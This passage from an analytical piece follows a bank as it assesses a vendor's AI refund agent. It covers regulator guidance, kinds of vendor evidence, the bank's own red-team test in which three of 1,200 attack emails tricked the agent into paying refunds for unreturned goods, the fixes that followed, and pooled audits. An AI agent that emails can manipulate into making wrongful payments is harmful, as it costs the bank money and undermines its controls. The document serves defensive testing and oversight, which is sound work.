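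In Practice 11, which covers attacks, the FSB recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, using red teams to test for prompt injection, and including AI in the scenarios that banks rehearse. A British forum of authorities and financial firms added such scenarios to its shared library in 2026. In one, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a bank's internal controls, create staff accounts and commit fraud at scale. The bank could rehearse a smaller incident, in which the refund agent starts paying false claims at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The rehearsal would show whether anyone on duty knows how to switch the agent off and has the authority to do so.

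### What the evidence establishes

The bank could collect six kinds of evidence about the refund agent:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the vendor is willing to state in writing | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the vendor's listed controls worked over a period | Whether an email can trick the agent |
| AIUC-1 certificate | That an identified configuration met the scheme's requirements | Whether the bank's configuration would |
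| Outside rating, such as Adversa AI's AIRQ | How one rater compares the product with others | How the bank's settings change the risk |
| Red-team report | Which attacks worked on the tested copy | Untried attacks and later versions |
| The bank's own test | How the bank's configuration handled the chosen cases | The vendor's internal controls, rare failures and later changes |

A vendor's documents can all be accurate and competently prepared even though none describes the agent that the bank would run. Suppose the vendor answers in the questionnaire that a person approves every large refund and, when the bank asks, explains that "large" means over €500. The SOC 2 report covers security for the year to 30 June and excludes the model's developer. AIUC certified the agent with a €50 refund limit and the vendor's payment server, but the bank wants a €100 limit and will connect its own server.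 A red team made 6,000 attempts in August, and the vendor fixed the weaknesses the team found but switched to a new model version in October.

The outside rating deserves the least weight. Banks already buy ratings of their suppliers' computer security, which rating firms compile largely by scanning systems visible from the internet. Such a scan might reveal an outdated web server but couldn't show how much the agent's payment account can refund. AIRQ ranks agents, but the bank's exposure depends heavily on the agent's settings. A rating may be more useful after the purchase, when a sudden fall would give the bank a simple reason to ask the vendor what happened.

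The bank's risk staff therefore spend three weeks in November testing a copy of the agent with the bank's own settings. They first write down the pass marks: no refunds for unreturned goods, no disclosure of another customer's details, and correct decisions on at least 97% of ordinary emails. They then send 1,200 attack emails and 600 ordinary ones. Three attacks win refunds for unreturned goods, but none extracts another customer's details. The agent handles 588 of the ordinary emails correctly, or 98%. The testers also find that the agent's account on the bank's payment server can refund any sum. Finally, they slip 20 wrong refunds into the approval queue, and the bank's employees approve seven of them.

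The bank now requires a warehouse scan before each payment and limits the account to €100 per refund. Another 1,200 attacks then produce no refunds and reveal no details. The approval queue is harder to fix. The FSB suggests dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. If two employees each missed 35% of wrong refunds independently, both would miss about 12%. But they would read the same summary from the agent, so the real figure would probably be higher. The bank decides that, for now, staff will handle refunds above €100 without the agent.

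### The decision record

The risk department records the decision in a form that somebody else could check a year later:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Conditional approval for a six-month pilot. The head of customer service owns the agent, and the risk department can suspend it. |
| Scope | Emails about returned goods from 5% of customers, with the model version, instructions and servers that the bank tested |
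| Operating envelope | At most €100 per refund and €3,000 a day, only to the card that paid and only after a warehouse scan. The agent can read only the orders of the customer who wrote in. |
| Evidence | The vendor's SOC 2 report, a certificate for another configuration, a red-team report on an older model, and the bank's November tests |
| Findings | Three wrong refunds in 1,200 attacks, and none after the repair. An unlimited payment account, now limited. Staff approved 7 of 20 wrong refunds, which remains unresolved. |
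| Residual risk | Up to €9,000 in wrong payments over a weekend, a small chance of leaks, and some refusals of genuine claims |
| Conditions | Notice of model changes, a right to audit, nightly test emails, a check of payments every working day, and a practised way to switch the agent off |
| Reassessment | After a material change or an incident, and in any case before the pilot ends |

The €9,000 is three times the daily limit, because nobody checks Friday's payments until Monday. Checking at weekends too would reduce it to about €3,000. The bank can't set a similar limit on leaks. Although none of the last 1,200 attacks caused a leak, the true rate could still be about one in 400, and that estimate applies only to attacks like the ones the bank tried.

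The record also has to list the material changes. Besides a new model, a higher limit or a new group of customers, these should include a new tool or supplier and wider permissions. A near miss or a newly published type of attack should also prompt a review. AIUC's longer list includes changes to prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails. If the bank applied that list literally to a vendor that changes its instructions 180 times a year, it would have to do a reassessment every two days. Even a targeted review would be too much work at that rate. The bank could instead rerun its nightly emails and a stored set of attacks after each change of wording, and have people investigate only if the results get worse. The risk staff would still have to review a new model.

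AIUC also suggests giving each deployment a status, such as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. This is useful because it shows when an assessment has lapsed. If the vendor replaces the model, the record should show the agent as due for reassessment that same day, and somebody has to decide whether the agent keeps paying refunds until it is reassessed.

### Testing alone or together

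No examination of the vendor could have revealed the unlimited payment account or the inattentive approvers, because both belonged to the bank. This is the best argument that evidence about even an excellent provider can't show that one customer's configuration is safe.

The claim is much weaker for the parts that customers share. The vendor's other clients use the same hosting and probably the same model version, so they can learn a lot from a good test of those parts for one client. The vendor's red team could have found the three successful attacks. If the vendor sold the agent with fixed settings, tests of one client's agent would apply to nearly everything about another client's except its documents, connections and staff.

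An operating envelope could therefore help vendors as well as banks. The vendor could publish one, for example refunds of up to €100 through either of two named payment servers, and pay an assessor to test the agent at those limits. A bank that stayed within the envelope would only need to check its own permissions, connections and staff, while one that wanted a €5,000 limit would have to arrange its own tests. The assessor couldn't try every combination of settings, but a bank would learn more from the assessor's results than from a certificate for an agent with a €50 limit.

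Having every customer test everything would be expensive. If ten banks each paid $200,000 for their own audit of the shared parts, plus $30,000 to check their own settings and staff, they would spend $2.3 million, and the vendor would have to accommodate ten teams of auditors. If they pooled the audit and still paid for their own checks, they would spend $500,000. The saving probably matters most to small banks, which might otherwise not audit the shared parts in depth.

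The FSB accepts pooled audits where appropriate, and European banks and insurers have already audited large cloud providers jointly. DORA's technical standards also allow pooled audits. They let banks use certificates and suppliers' own audit reports too, but for critical functions a bank can't rely on these alone over time. The US guidance lets banks that use the same supplier share the work of checking it, within antitrust law, though each bank remains responsible for its own decision.

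Banks that share an audit also share its mistakes. If ten banks rely on one pooled audit with a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, there is a 20% chance that all ten miss it. If each has a separate audit with the same miss rate, and the misses are independent, two banks would miss the flaw on average, but the chance that all ten would is about one in ten million. If the banks also told each other what they found, one discovery could protect them all. Unless the others share their findings, each bank faces a 20% risk either way, so it has little reason to pay for a separate audit. Its supervisor has more reason to worry, because a flaw in ten banks at once is harder to contain than a flaw in two.

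A second pooled audit by a different firm would be a fairly cheap improvement, raising the total cost to $700,000, still less than a third of the cost of separate testing. If the two firms' misses were independent, the chance that both overlooked the flaw would fall to 4%. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, it would be about 9%.

GFMA argues that dependence on a few AI providers is a problem for the whole financial system, which individual banks shouldn't have to manage alone. The same reasoning applies to dependence on a few assessors. EU banks already report their computing contracts to supervisors under DORA. If they also reported which firm's assessment they relied on for each agent, supervisors could see how many banks one firm's mistake might affect.
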